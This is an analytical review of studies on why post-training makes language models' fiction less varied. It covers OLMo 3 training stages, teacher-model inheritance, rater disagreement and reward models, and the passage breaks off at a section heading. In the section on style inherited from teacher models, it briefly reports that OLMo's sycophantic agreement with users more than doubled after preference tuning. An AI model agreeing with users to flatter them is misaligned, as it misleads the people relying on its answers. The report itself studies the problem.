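In one of the workshop stories, a painter wakes up after a painted room has seemed to cross into ordinary life. The human author has him smell bacon frying. The base model writes "Something was terribly wrong", and the final model has him sit up feeling "strangely refreshed".

The base model already differed from human writers before later training. Its share of conflict was more than twice the human share, which Li and colleagues attribute to the amount of emotional genre fiction on the web. That explanation is incomplete, since the base model's endings to the workshop and StoryStar stories had about as much conflict as the human ones. Later training brought the model closer to human writers on conflict, from 27 percentage points too high to 12 too low. On neutral sentences it moved the model slightly farther away, from 15.5 points too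 low to 16.4 too high. Li and colleagues write that training overshot and left the final model farther from human writers than the base model had been, but by their own figures it was farther only on neutral sentences.

The largest change was in style. Li and colleagues used embeddings designed to capture style separately from content, and compared how much the endings varied from story to story. With human variance set at 1, the base model's variance was 6.03. It fell to 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after DPO, then rose slightly to 0.52 after RLVR, so by this measure nearly all of the decline happened at SFT.

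Much of the 6.03 comes from how the experiment treated the base model, whose New Yorker endings averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences. An average style computed from so few sentences is noisy. When Li and colleagues compared eight sentences per ending, the figures became 2.50 for the base model, 0.44 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO.

The base model had also received only the bare story, while the other checkpoints were told to continue it in the same tone and voice. Adding that instruction before the story cut the base model's variance from 3.02 to 0.70 without any training. SFT then lowered it to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34, a drop of 0.18 each time. These figures come from a separate calculation, so the starting value differs again.

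The variance among the five continuations of a single opening fell to 83% of the base model's after SFT and to 37% after DPO, so by this measure DPO did most of the narrowing. The measure compares the model only with itself, not with many authors, whose work might be expected to vary more than one model's endings.

#### One voice for three kinds of story

The human endings differed greatly in style between The New Yorker and the two other collections. On Li and colleagues' measure, the largest distance between collections was 0.61 for the human endings and 0.01 for the final model's. The final model wrote much the same kind of prose whichever story it was finishing, although it was instructed to keep to the original's style. Training moved the model away from The New Yorker and toward the workshop stories, while its distance from StoryStar stayed small.

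An editor might call some of these changes improvements, since editing also removes melodrama and makes style more consistent. Li and colleagues reply that The New Yorker is the most heavily edited of the three sources and that training moved the model away from it.

Training that rewarded popular taste would be expected to produce convergence on common fiction, but so would imitating a large number of ordinary stories. Li and colleagues decline to infer a mechanism. They list possible causes: conventional raters, task-oriented SFT answers, the pressure of checkable rewards, and reward models fitted to broad preferences. They say that separating these would require controlled changes to the training data. They also did not test whether readers find the later endings flatter.

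Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma model on all three collections, and the share of surprise and conflict fell in all nine cases. The variance of style did not always fall, and in Llama's endings to the workshop stories it rose from 0.75 to 1.35 times the human level. Even in OLMo, the size of the effect depends on the measure. The final model's endings still varied 73% as much as the human ones on plain features such as comma frequency and average word length.

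### Two routes from the same base model

Post-training produced two versions of OLMo 3, an assistant and a reasoning model, which allows a comparison that a single series of checkpoints can't provide. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the two at 7 billion parameters in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The reasoning model, Think, writes out its working before it answers, while the assistant, Instruct, answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data.

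Karouzos and colleagues gave the checkpoints prompts from 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to story writing, and collected 16 answers to each. They measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version and task | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
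| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the SFT data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote Think's example answers, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. They advise developers who want varied output to draw on several models with different training.

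The order of training complicates this comparison, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost most of its variety, and further SFT on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the loss. SFT can therefore either narrow or widen a model's output, depending on the examples. But for stories, the second round restored only about 12% of the loss, so the case for using more teachers is much weaker for fiction than it is overall.

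DPO's apparent contribution also depends on how much variety is left when it begins. Averaged over all tasks, DPO removed 4 percentage points of the base model's variety from Think and 23 from Instruct, but Think had far less left by then. In the stories, DPO removed similar shares of the remaining variety, 15% for Think and 18% for Instruct. Measuring losses against the base model's variety can therefore make a later stage look harmless just because less variety was left to remove.

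A third group of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks other than writing. They kept about 100% of the base model's variety in stories, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so the training didn't improve the stories either. This is evidence against formulaic fiction being a side effect of RLVR, at least for a model of this size with no reward for writing.

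#### Better stories, or fewer bad ones

The final versions of both Think and Instruct beat the base model in 97.3% of comparisons between stories. Most of that advantage was already present after SFT, when Instruct won 93.1%. The judge was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the percentages may partly reflect a preference for the prose of tuned models. Still, the margin is large enough to suggest that some of the base model's variety was bad stories.

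For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could distinguish a loss of variety among correct answers from a drop in mistakes. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of the coding tests. No comparable calculation exists for stories, where a strange plot and a failed one can be equally far from the rest in an embedding.

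Between the base model and the final version of Think, the stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. A measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that training had made the model more varied.

Switching off Think's written reasoning restored little of the variety. In stories, it raised the score from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's.

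### Whether fine-tuning creates sameness or reveals it

If SFT accounts for so much of the loss, the similarity might come from the example answers, or it might already be in the base model and emerge with a prompt or a little training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that it comes from the base model, although West had earlier found with Potts that tuned models did worse than base models on creative tasks.

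Fortier and colleagues took the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Tülu 3. The table gives the average similarity between answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
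| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the answers had already converged after SFT and that the later stages added only modestly to this. That fits OLMo better than Tülu, because DPO closed about a third of Tülu's remaining distance from a similarity of 1, compared with about a seventh of OLMo's. Schaeffer and colleagues had also found that answers to these requests typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, so Tülu's 0.71 after SFT is poor evidence that its ideas had converged. The table also has no figures for the base models, which don't reliably answer requests without special prompting, so it can't be used to measure how much SFT changed.

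#### Time as a sandwich

The next experiments tested SFT directly. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the most common comparison for a topic made up 39% of the answers.

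The training examples hadn't contained these comparisons, so the model must have already favored them. To see whether SFT could change this, Fortier and colleagues trained new copies with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor was the one the model already used most, its average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1 to 12% of answers. When it was implausible, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't use it and kept comparing time to a river.

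Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up limits that conclusion, because the model learned to call time a sandwich when the training data contained five to seven copies of that metaphor. A model that writes hundreds of thousands of example answers for another model will repeat its habits far more than seven times. The experiment shows that one odd example has little influence, but it leaves open whether a student model can learn the names and plots its teacher model uses most.

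Claude wrote the added metaphors, including the 30 meant to teach only the format. Excluding the five topics and their likely comparisons prevents direct copying, but training on these metaphors could still have made Llama generally more likely to write the kind an assistant writes.

#### Getting an assistant's answers from a base model

Fortier and colleagues used no fine-tuning in their last experiment. They gave three base models the beginning of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and let them complete it. Llama's completions compared time to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the sentence, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river, while 85% of OLMo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief.

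Examples had a similar effect. After three common metaphors, such as love as a drug, Llama chose a river 82% of the time. After three less familiar ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, it chose a river 27% of the time and spread most of its other answers over 26 other comparisons. How varied a base model's output is depends on what kind of text the prompt suggests. Li and colleagues saw the same thing when a plain instruction cut their base model's variance of style.

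This is good evidence that some of the sameness comes from pretraining, but it doesn't show that later training only reveals it. OLMo's base model favored comparing time to a thief, yet after SFT its sample answer compares time to a river. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that favorites can change, and suggest that base models hold several strong associations, which different prompts and training data bring out. If so, something in the training data still had to bring out the river.

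Rivers and thieves are also old human clichés, so a model can learn them from human writing. Human writing can't explain a name like Elara, which is almost absent from human fiction. A base model might associate the name especially with AI stories, since recent web text contains many of them. If so, a prompt that makes the base model sound like an assistant may bring out habits it learned from other assistants. Fortier and colleagues also raise the possibility that Qwen, which converged with less prompting than the other two models, had seen more assistant-like text.

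### Why the studies disagree

The training stage that appears to remove the most variety depends on the measure, even when OLMo is writing stories in every case. The last column of the table below gives the share of the drop in variety from the base model to the DPO model that happened during SFT. The first four rows use figures from Li and colleagues, and the last uses figures from Karouzos and colleagues for the Instruct version. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

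| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Part lost at SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style across New Yorker endings, base model given the bare story | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 94% |
| Style across New Yorker endings, base model given an instruction | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Style across StoryStar endings, base model given an instruction | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | none |
| Style among five endings to one opening | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 27% |
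| Meaning among 16 stories from one prompt | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 84% |

The last two rows both compare repeated attempts at one prompt, but the loss of variety is attributed to DPO in one and to SFT in the other. This disagreement could be due to model size (32 billion parameters compared with 7 billion) or to three features of the experiments.

One difference between the two studies is how they measure variety. Li and colleagues' embeddings are meant to ignore content, so two stories about a lighthouse keeper count as different if they are written in different voices. Karouzos and colleagues' embeddings respond to content, so the same two stories would count as similar. Both results could be correct if SFT determines what a model writes about and DPO determines how it writes. That is a guess, since neither study measured both content and style on the same stories.

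The prompts also differ in how much they leave undecided. The shortest New Yorker openings average more than a thousand words, and by that point the author has chosen the characters, the setting and most of the plot for the model. A short writing prompt leaves all of these choices open, so a model can reuse the settings and names it produces most often, such as Elias. Li and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound.

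Variety also depends on sampling. A model chooses each word at random from its estimated probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely words. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T before choosing. If one word is twice as likely as another, it becomes 3.2 times as likely at a temperature of 0.6, which Karouzos and colleagues used, but only 1.8 times as likely at 1.2, which Li and colleagues used. A low temperature therefore reduces variety as sharpening does in training, but to a smaller degree. A high temperature can make a base model's text ramble, which may be why Li's base model averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors.

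Temperature can't explain the main result. Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0, where its stories scored 0.59 for variety instead of 0.54. Both scores are far above the finished models' 0.20. Fortier and colleagues tried several sampling settings on their fine-tuned Llama and found that the average share of the favorite metaphor ranged from 28% to 48%, but the favorite changed in only one case.

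Although the studies differ, most of their measurements already show a loss of variety after SFT, so preference tuning is unlikely to explain all of it. DPO usually reduces variety further, sometimes by a lot. RLVR has little effect on variety in stories and open-ended answers, which suggests that checkable rewards are not the main cause either.

### Style inherited from teacher models

For OLMo 3, other language models did most of the work of writing the SFT answers and comparing the pairs used for DPO, though the names of these stages suggest that people did it.

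Karouzos and colleagues name GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as sources of Instruct's SFT answers, in addition to the two teacher models used for Think. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the dataset list, in which WildChat supplies about 302,000 of roughly 2.1 million examples. WildChat contains people's requests and ChatGPT's answers to them.

The DPO data had even less to do with human judgment. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), about 125,000 pairs came from a method called delta learning, and a GPT model judged roughly another 125,000. In delta learning, a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the chosen answer, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected one. The developer assumes that the larger model did better, without anyone comparing the two answers.

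*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Think directly on the large model's answers made it worse on every test, while pairing the same answers with the small model's answers made it better. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which can include habits that have nothing to do with quality.

Suppose the large model names a character Elara in 4% of its stories and the small model does so in 1%. When only one story in a pair contains the name, that story will be the chosen one about 80% of the time. DPO would treat this as a four-to-one preference for Elara, although no person or model had expressed one.

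Something similar seems to have happened with flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that OLMo's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. The rate was higher in a model trained only on the delta-learning pairs than in one trained only on the pairs that GPT judged. No judge had chosen the agreeable answers in the delta-learning pairs, so the students must have learned the trait from a difference between the two Qwen models. This shows that DPO can transmit a trait without a rater, though it doesn't prove that prose style passes from model to model in the same way.

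OLMo's stories became more alike during DPO, even though half of the pairs had no judge and a language model judged most of the others. This counts somewhat against the claim that pooling raters' preferences makes prose formulaic. The loss of variety at this stage fits strong optimization on any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, whatever produced it.

#### Could human raters still be responsible?

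Human taste could have reached OLMo indirectly. OpenAI used people's comparisons to tune the models that led to ChatGPT, ChatGPT wrote the answers in WildChat, and OLMo learned from those answers. Hamilton and Mimno found that stock names and settings become more common in OLMo's later training data. These are also more likely to come from other models' writing than from human novels. Fortier and colleagues cite research in which student models inherited their teachers' lack of diversity and made it worse.

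Inheritance could also explain why adding teachers did so little to vary OLMo's stories. If one teacher sets 90% of its stories in lighthouses and another sets 10% there, a student that imitates both equally will set 50% there, making it more varied than the first teacher. But if both teachers set 90% of their stories in lighthouses, the student will too, and adding more teachers like them won't change that. The second case is plausible because different companies' models resemble each other.

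Yet a student model copies its teacher's habits regardless of where they came from. ChatGPT may favor lighthouse keepers because human raters liked them, because its developer trained it to avoid copyrighted characters, or because optimization magnified an accidental preference. OLMo would inherit the same stories in each case. Think lost 56% of its variety in stories when it learned from its two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, even though R1's own published training used preference-based reward models only in its late stages.

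Training one model to copy another can also reduce variety by itself. If the teacher model writes a murder mystery narrated by a parrot once in 10,000 stories, and a developer collects 5,000 of its stories, there is about a 61% chance that the collection will include no such mystery. The student model then has no example to learn from, even though no rater rejected one.

To separate these possibilities, a developer could fine-tune three copies of one base model on different answers to the same prompts. The first copy would learn from answers written by people, the second from a teacher model's answers before its preference tuning, and the third from the same teacher's answers afterwards. If the third copy's stories were much more alike than the second's, the effect of the teacher's preference tuning would have passed to the student. Whether that effect came from human taste would depend on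 who had rated the teacher's answers. If the second and third copies were equally repetitive but the first was not, the cause would be training on a model's answers, whether or not that model had been preference-tuned.

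## How far readers and raters share one taste

Pooling raters' choices can distort a model's prose only if the raters want different things. People who compare passages of creative writing disagree a lot, but that alone doesn't show that their tastes differ, because two readers with the same taste will also choose differently if they skim or if the passages are about equally good.

### Predicting one reader's choices

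For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) hired 60 people through the freelancing site Upwork and had each choose the better passage in 100 pairs. The passages were 150 words long, taken at random from old novels, Kindle previews, Reddit stories, poems and workshop fiction. Three people judged each of the 2,000 pairs, and in 600 of the pairs GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 had written one of the passages.

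Their agreement averaged 0.14 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Leaving aside "unsure" answers, this means two people picked the same passage about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

Chung and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict the choices. After learning from 90 of one person's choices, it predicted that person's other ten with 75.8% accuracy. When it learned from the three judges' majority verdicts instead, it predicted other majority verdicts with 67.7% accuracy.

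In *LiteraryTaste*, majority verdicts were harder to predict than one person's choices, which suggests that people had tastes of their own. If people differed only through carelessness, majority verdicts would have been easier to predict. Suppose all 60 people have the same taste but are careless enough to pick the better passage only 69% of the time. Two of them would agree on about 57% of pairs. Nobody could predict a single choice with more than 69% accuracy, but a majority of three would pick the better passage 77% of the time, because some mistakes cancel out.

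The size of the gap is unreliable, however. The researchers tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result, which inflates scores more when the test is small. A model that guessed at random would average 74% on the best of ten independent tries at a ten-pair test, and 55% with 200 pairs, roughly the number in each test of majority verdicts. Successive rounds of training produce similar models, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could account for much of the eight-point gap.

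Two simpler models in the same paper suggest that a good deal of taste is shared, because training on a person's own choices predicted that person's taste no better than training on other people's choices. The first model, a logistic regression that involved no choice among rounds, was about 62% accurate when trained on 90 choices by a single person. The second was 63% accurate for people whose choices were not in its training data. It gave each feature of a text nearly the same weight for everyone, with a small adjustment based on a survey of reading habits.

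The gap also doesn't measure how much readers lose when a developer trains one model on everybody's choices. Most of the study's pairs contained unrelated passages, so a person who likes poetry could choose the poem whatever its quality. In preference tuning, both answers respond to the same prompt, so a taste for poetry over science fiction seldom matters. Nobody in the study saw the same pair twice, so it has no direct measure of how consistent each person was.

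Readers who disagreed about much else mostly liked the AI passages. When made to choose, only six of the 60 picked the human passage more often than the AI one. This could happen if AI prose were a shared favorite, but also if it were a compromise. In the earlier example, each rater prefers the plain story in most comparisons, even though it is nobody's favorite.

### Lay readers and experts

Blind comparisons of AI and human writing had produced contradictory results for some time. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers often preferred AI-generated poems to those of canonical poets, even Shakespeare. In other studies that year, critics and professional writers strongly preferred human stories.

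Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that the studies' results differed because their readers wanted different things. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, range of topics and swings in emotion. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions. They then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features.

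The researchers grouped readers without using information about who was an expert, yet one group was mostly lay readers and the other mostly experts. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability were important to the mostly lay group, who seemed to like elaborate sentences as long as the text was easy to read. The mostly expert group cared more about the range of topics, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion.

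The difficulty is that each kind of reader judged different texts. The table covers four of the five datasets.

| Readers | AI texts | Human texts | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by a small fine-tuned model | Synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Stories by 12 models | Five stories written for the same prompt | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | Film synopses by GPT-4 | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
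| 7 critics and writers | Stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Stories from The New Yorker | 2.2% |

The more expert readers were shown stronger human writing, so business students might also have preferred The New Yorker. Some of the difference between the profiles may also come from the stories, because a model can't learn that a reader cares about sentence length if all the stories in that dataset have sentences of similar length. The 13 critics and writers are a small sample from which to generalize about expert taste.

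#### The same excerpts for both groups

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* by giving both groups the same pairs to judge. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programs, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, followed the same instructions, which included twenty sample passages by the author being imitated. The 28 writers then judged the excerpts as experts, though never their own work, and 131 people recruited through Prolific judged them as lay readers, all without knowing which excerpts came from a model.

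By majority vote, the experts judged the human excerpt better written in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the human excerpt in only 37.8% of pairs and the lay judges in 31.1%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, mainly because the experts moved 45 points toward the AI excerpts while the lay judges moved 13.

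After fine-tuning, the two groups look more alike in their majority votes than in their individual judgments. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment with 516 lay readers. The table combines results from the two papers. Its single-judgment figures for prompted models are calculated from the reported odds ratios.

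| Preferred the AI excerpt for quality | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority of three | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay judges, majority of five | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, single judgments | about 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers, single judgments | about 57% | 70% |

Measured by single judgments, the gap fell from roughly 30 points to 12, which is still statistically significant. The two columns also aren't perfectly matched, because the prompted excerpts covered 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned ones covered 30 authors and one model.

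When asked to explain their choices, lay judges praised writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, to imagery and to whether a passage explained too much. The experts also agreed with one another more about the quality of prompted excerpts, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for the 516 lay judges.

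Low agreement among lay readers could mean that their tastes vary or that many of them chose almost at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute it to diverse tastes, but a low kappa is consistent with either explanation. As a group, the readers clearly favored the AI excerpts, so their choices weren't entirely random.

The experts objected at least partly to the models' formulaic style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose the ones the detector rated more obviously AI-written, and a statistical analysis linked about a sixth of this effect to the density of clichés. Lay readers didn't mark down obviously AI-written text. If a developer hired only readers like these, their choices would do little to remove clichés, even if the clichés came from another source.

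Most experts and most lay readers preferred the same excerpts from the fine-tuned models, and these imitated writers as distinctive as Han Kang and George Saunders. One model could have satisfied a majority of both groups, which suggests that prose for a mixed audience doesn't have to be a bland compromise. But the comparison covers only short excerpts, and the models had trained on all of each author's books, while the human writers imitated the author after reading twenty samples. It doesn't show how these readers would have compared the AI excerpts with the authors' own work or with something the human writers had written in their own voices.

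### What reward models do with disagreement

If the pooled score worked as the theory describes, it would at least reflect raters' disagreement by giving a narrowly preferred answer only a small lead.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only in combined form. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers. A pair counted as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were.

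They trained reward models on each set and checked whether contested pairs received smaller score gaps than pairs on which raters agreed. The usual measure is the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, which would be 50% for a coin flip. The standard reward models achieved between 40% and 49%, so their score gaps were, if anything, slightly larger when raters disagreed. Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority verdict didn't help.

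This makes majority amplification worse than the formulas suggest. On MultiPref, a reward model trained on majority verdicts gave the higher-scoring answer an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed. Suppose it gives the same 79% to an answer in a pair that splits raters evenly. If both answers started out equally likely, the exact optimum with β = 0.1 would make that answer more than 500,000 times as likely as the other, even though no majority preferred it.

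A model judge did no better at identifying contested pairs on MultiPref, where it named a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often in contested pairs than in agreed ones. The researchers' own reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, were better at identifying contested pairs, scoring 58 to 65%.

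Zhang and colleagues also examined why raters disagreed. In hand-checked samples, the most common reason was length, a factor in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Aesthetic taste was a factor in 14% and 22%, respectively. Given the share of all pairs that were contested, differences in aesthetic taste affected about one pair in twenty in each set. Such differences are presumably more common among requests for stories, which make up only a fraction of either set.

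The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than error. That is plausible, but they inferred the reasons by reading the answers. Finding a sensible reason for a disagreement doesn't prove that either person had it in mind, or that they would make the same choice again.

#### When trained raters agree about quality

Reward models have trouble picking the better of two texts even when people agree on it. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in 51 categories ranging from poems to meeting minutes. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and tried to exclude pairs of very different lengths. Raters with eight hours of training scored the rest for creativity and style. The researchers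 kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

Four standard reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, though one of them was built for mathematics and another reached 62.6% in English. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging averaged about 65%. The 81.8% that the abstract reports for this type is the best model's result in English.

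Agreement between two out of three raters is a weak filter, because if three people each pick one of two texts, at least two must agree. Some of the "better" texts may therefore have won by chance, which would limit any model's accuracy. The control for length was also loose, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. But the best model's 81.8% accuracy shows that the raters' preferences were partly predictable.

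WritingPreferenceBench suggests that a reward model trained mostly on general helpfulness may hardly detect literary quality. A developer who used it to improve stories would then be optimizing for whatever else affects the score, such as length or a favored phrase, even if all the raters had identical taste in fiction. The benchmark doesn't test whether pooling suppresses minority tastes, because it leaves out pairs on which raters had no clear preference.

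### How much "quick" explains

The complaint about quick choices could mean that raters spend little time, read only a short passage, or see a phrase once that users will see many times. Each of these would affect a model's prose differently.

The time raters spend on each comparison varies considerably from study to study. The *LiteraryTaste* participants spent two to five hours on the survey and the 100 pairs, or at most one to three minutes per pair. At an ordinary reading speed, 300 words take a little over a minute, so most people had time to read both passages once. Chung and colleagues dropped two participants who had averaged less than ten seconds per pair.

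An experiment on overused words found much more carelessness. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters favor the words that tuned models overuse. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the same scientific abstracts, and looked for words that the tuned version used more. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, while the base version used it four times per million.

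They then made 30 pairs of abstracts, each abstract about 105 words long. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same content, but one had many of the words the tuned model uses especially often and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, since technology companies often hire raters in such places. Two items contained, in the middle of the text, an instruction to click the left button. Of the 389 people who completed enough of the task, 158 (about 41%) failed this check.

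Juzek and Ward also excluded people who repeatedly answered too fast to have read the text. They set a lenient cutoff of 40% of an estimated minimum reading time, or around 15 seconds for two abstracts of this length. In all, they excluded 46.8% of the participants. The rest preferred the abstract with more of the favored words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons, a small but statistically significant lead.

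With β = 0.1, a lead of that size would raise the wordier version from half of a model's output to 72%. But the experiment doesn't establish that the words caused the preference, because the model wrote the abstracts separately and they may differ in other ways. The tuned Llama had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which could have introduced some of the words before any rater's choice affected it.

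Raters who click at random make a model's output less one-sided rather than teaching it a particular style. Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer one abstract and an equal number of inattentive raters click at random. The combined preference falls to 55%, and at β = 0.1 the favored abstract's share of output falls from 98% to 88%. Hasty rating can make prose formulaic only if people who skim are drawn to something they would reject on a careful reading, as in Scott Alexander's account of sentences that sound literary for half a second.

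Juzek and Ward's result doesn't test that account, because they didn't vary how long people had to read. They did find the preference among people who had passed the checks, so it wasn't limited to inattentive readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges are further evidence against haste as the main explanation. They had to justify each choice in two to five sentences with quotations from the text, so they couldn't have judged at a glance. Unlike the experts, they still chose the prompted models' excerpts slightly more often than the human ones.

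First impressions can also sway experts. After learning that they had sometimes preferred AI excerpts, one of the writers said they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Another said that with short pieces lacking context, the "initial reaction often takes over". Both writers were explaining their choices after the fact and had just had an unpleasant surprise, but their comments suggest that having to choose between two short excerpts can favor polish even when raters can take their time, as these two could.

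The length of an excerpt limits what raters can object to. A reader of 150 words can notice a bad metaphor, but can't tell that the story has no subplot or that the narrator will explain its theme at the end. Russell and colleagues found both traits in AI stories that averaged almost 5,000 words. Raters would need to read more of the story to notice such traits, and more time with a short excerpt wouldn't help.

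Repeated exposure may even reverse a preference. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward tested whether 201 people in India preferred abstracts that contained notorious AI words. The results were inconclusive, partly because participants became wary of "delve" in the first sentence of an abstract. They may have known the word's reputation, or they may have tired of it during the session, since half of the test pairs had it in an opening sentence. For their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward removed the 21 best-known AI words. They found a preference for words that people hadn't yet learned to associate with AI, which fits the overexposure account.

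### Averaging, recruitment and haste

People who blame raters for formulaic prose often treat three faults as one: averaging different tastes, hiring raters of one kind, and asking for hasty judgments. Each could occur without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose 60% of lay readers and 20% of experts prefer a polished story to a strange one when they choose quickly. A panel with nine lay raters for every expert will prefer the polished story by 56% to 44%, while a panel with equal numbers of each will prefer the strange story by 60% to 40%. Both panels pool their choices in the same way, so the difference comes entirely from who was recruited.

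This fault seems real for the excerpts by prompted models, because experts and lay readers favored different texts. But experts aren't necessarily the right panel. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story are not experts, and a developer who hires lay raters may be giving those users what they want. Juzek and Ward searched a collection of texts from many varieties of English and found no evidence that any one variety particularly favors the words that ChatGPT overuses. This counts against a popular explanation for its overuse of "delve", which is that the raters came from countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common.

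Rushed reading could produce the same result as poor recruitment. If the lay-heavy panel had time for a second reading, and only 45% of its lay members still preferred the polished story, the strange one would win by 57.5% to 42.5% with the same raters. Rushed reading is the least tested of the three faults, since none of the experiments described here gave the same people the same texts with different amounts of time.

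Averaging would remain a problem even with a balanced panel and unlimited time. If 60% of that panel prefers the strange story, strong optimization leads the model to write almost nothing else, although 40% of readers prefer the polished one. Hiring better raters or paying them to read slowly might change which story the majority prefers, but the minority would still get a story they like less. To serve both groups, the model would need to know something about who is reading, which is the aim of personalized training.

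## Attempts to make AI writing more varied

Researchers have tried to restore variety by changing the quantity that training maximizes, the pairs of answers it learns from, the prompt, the example answers, or whose preferences count. Each attempt also tests explanations of why variety was lost. If variety returns while training still uses the same pooled choices, pooling can't be the only cause. A method's success is weaker evidence for any particular cause, because rewarding unusual stories will make a model more varied whatever made it repetitive.

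### Splitting the KL penalty

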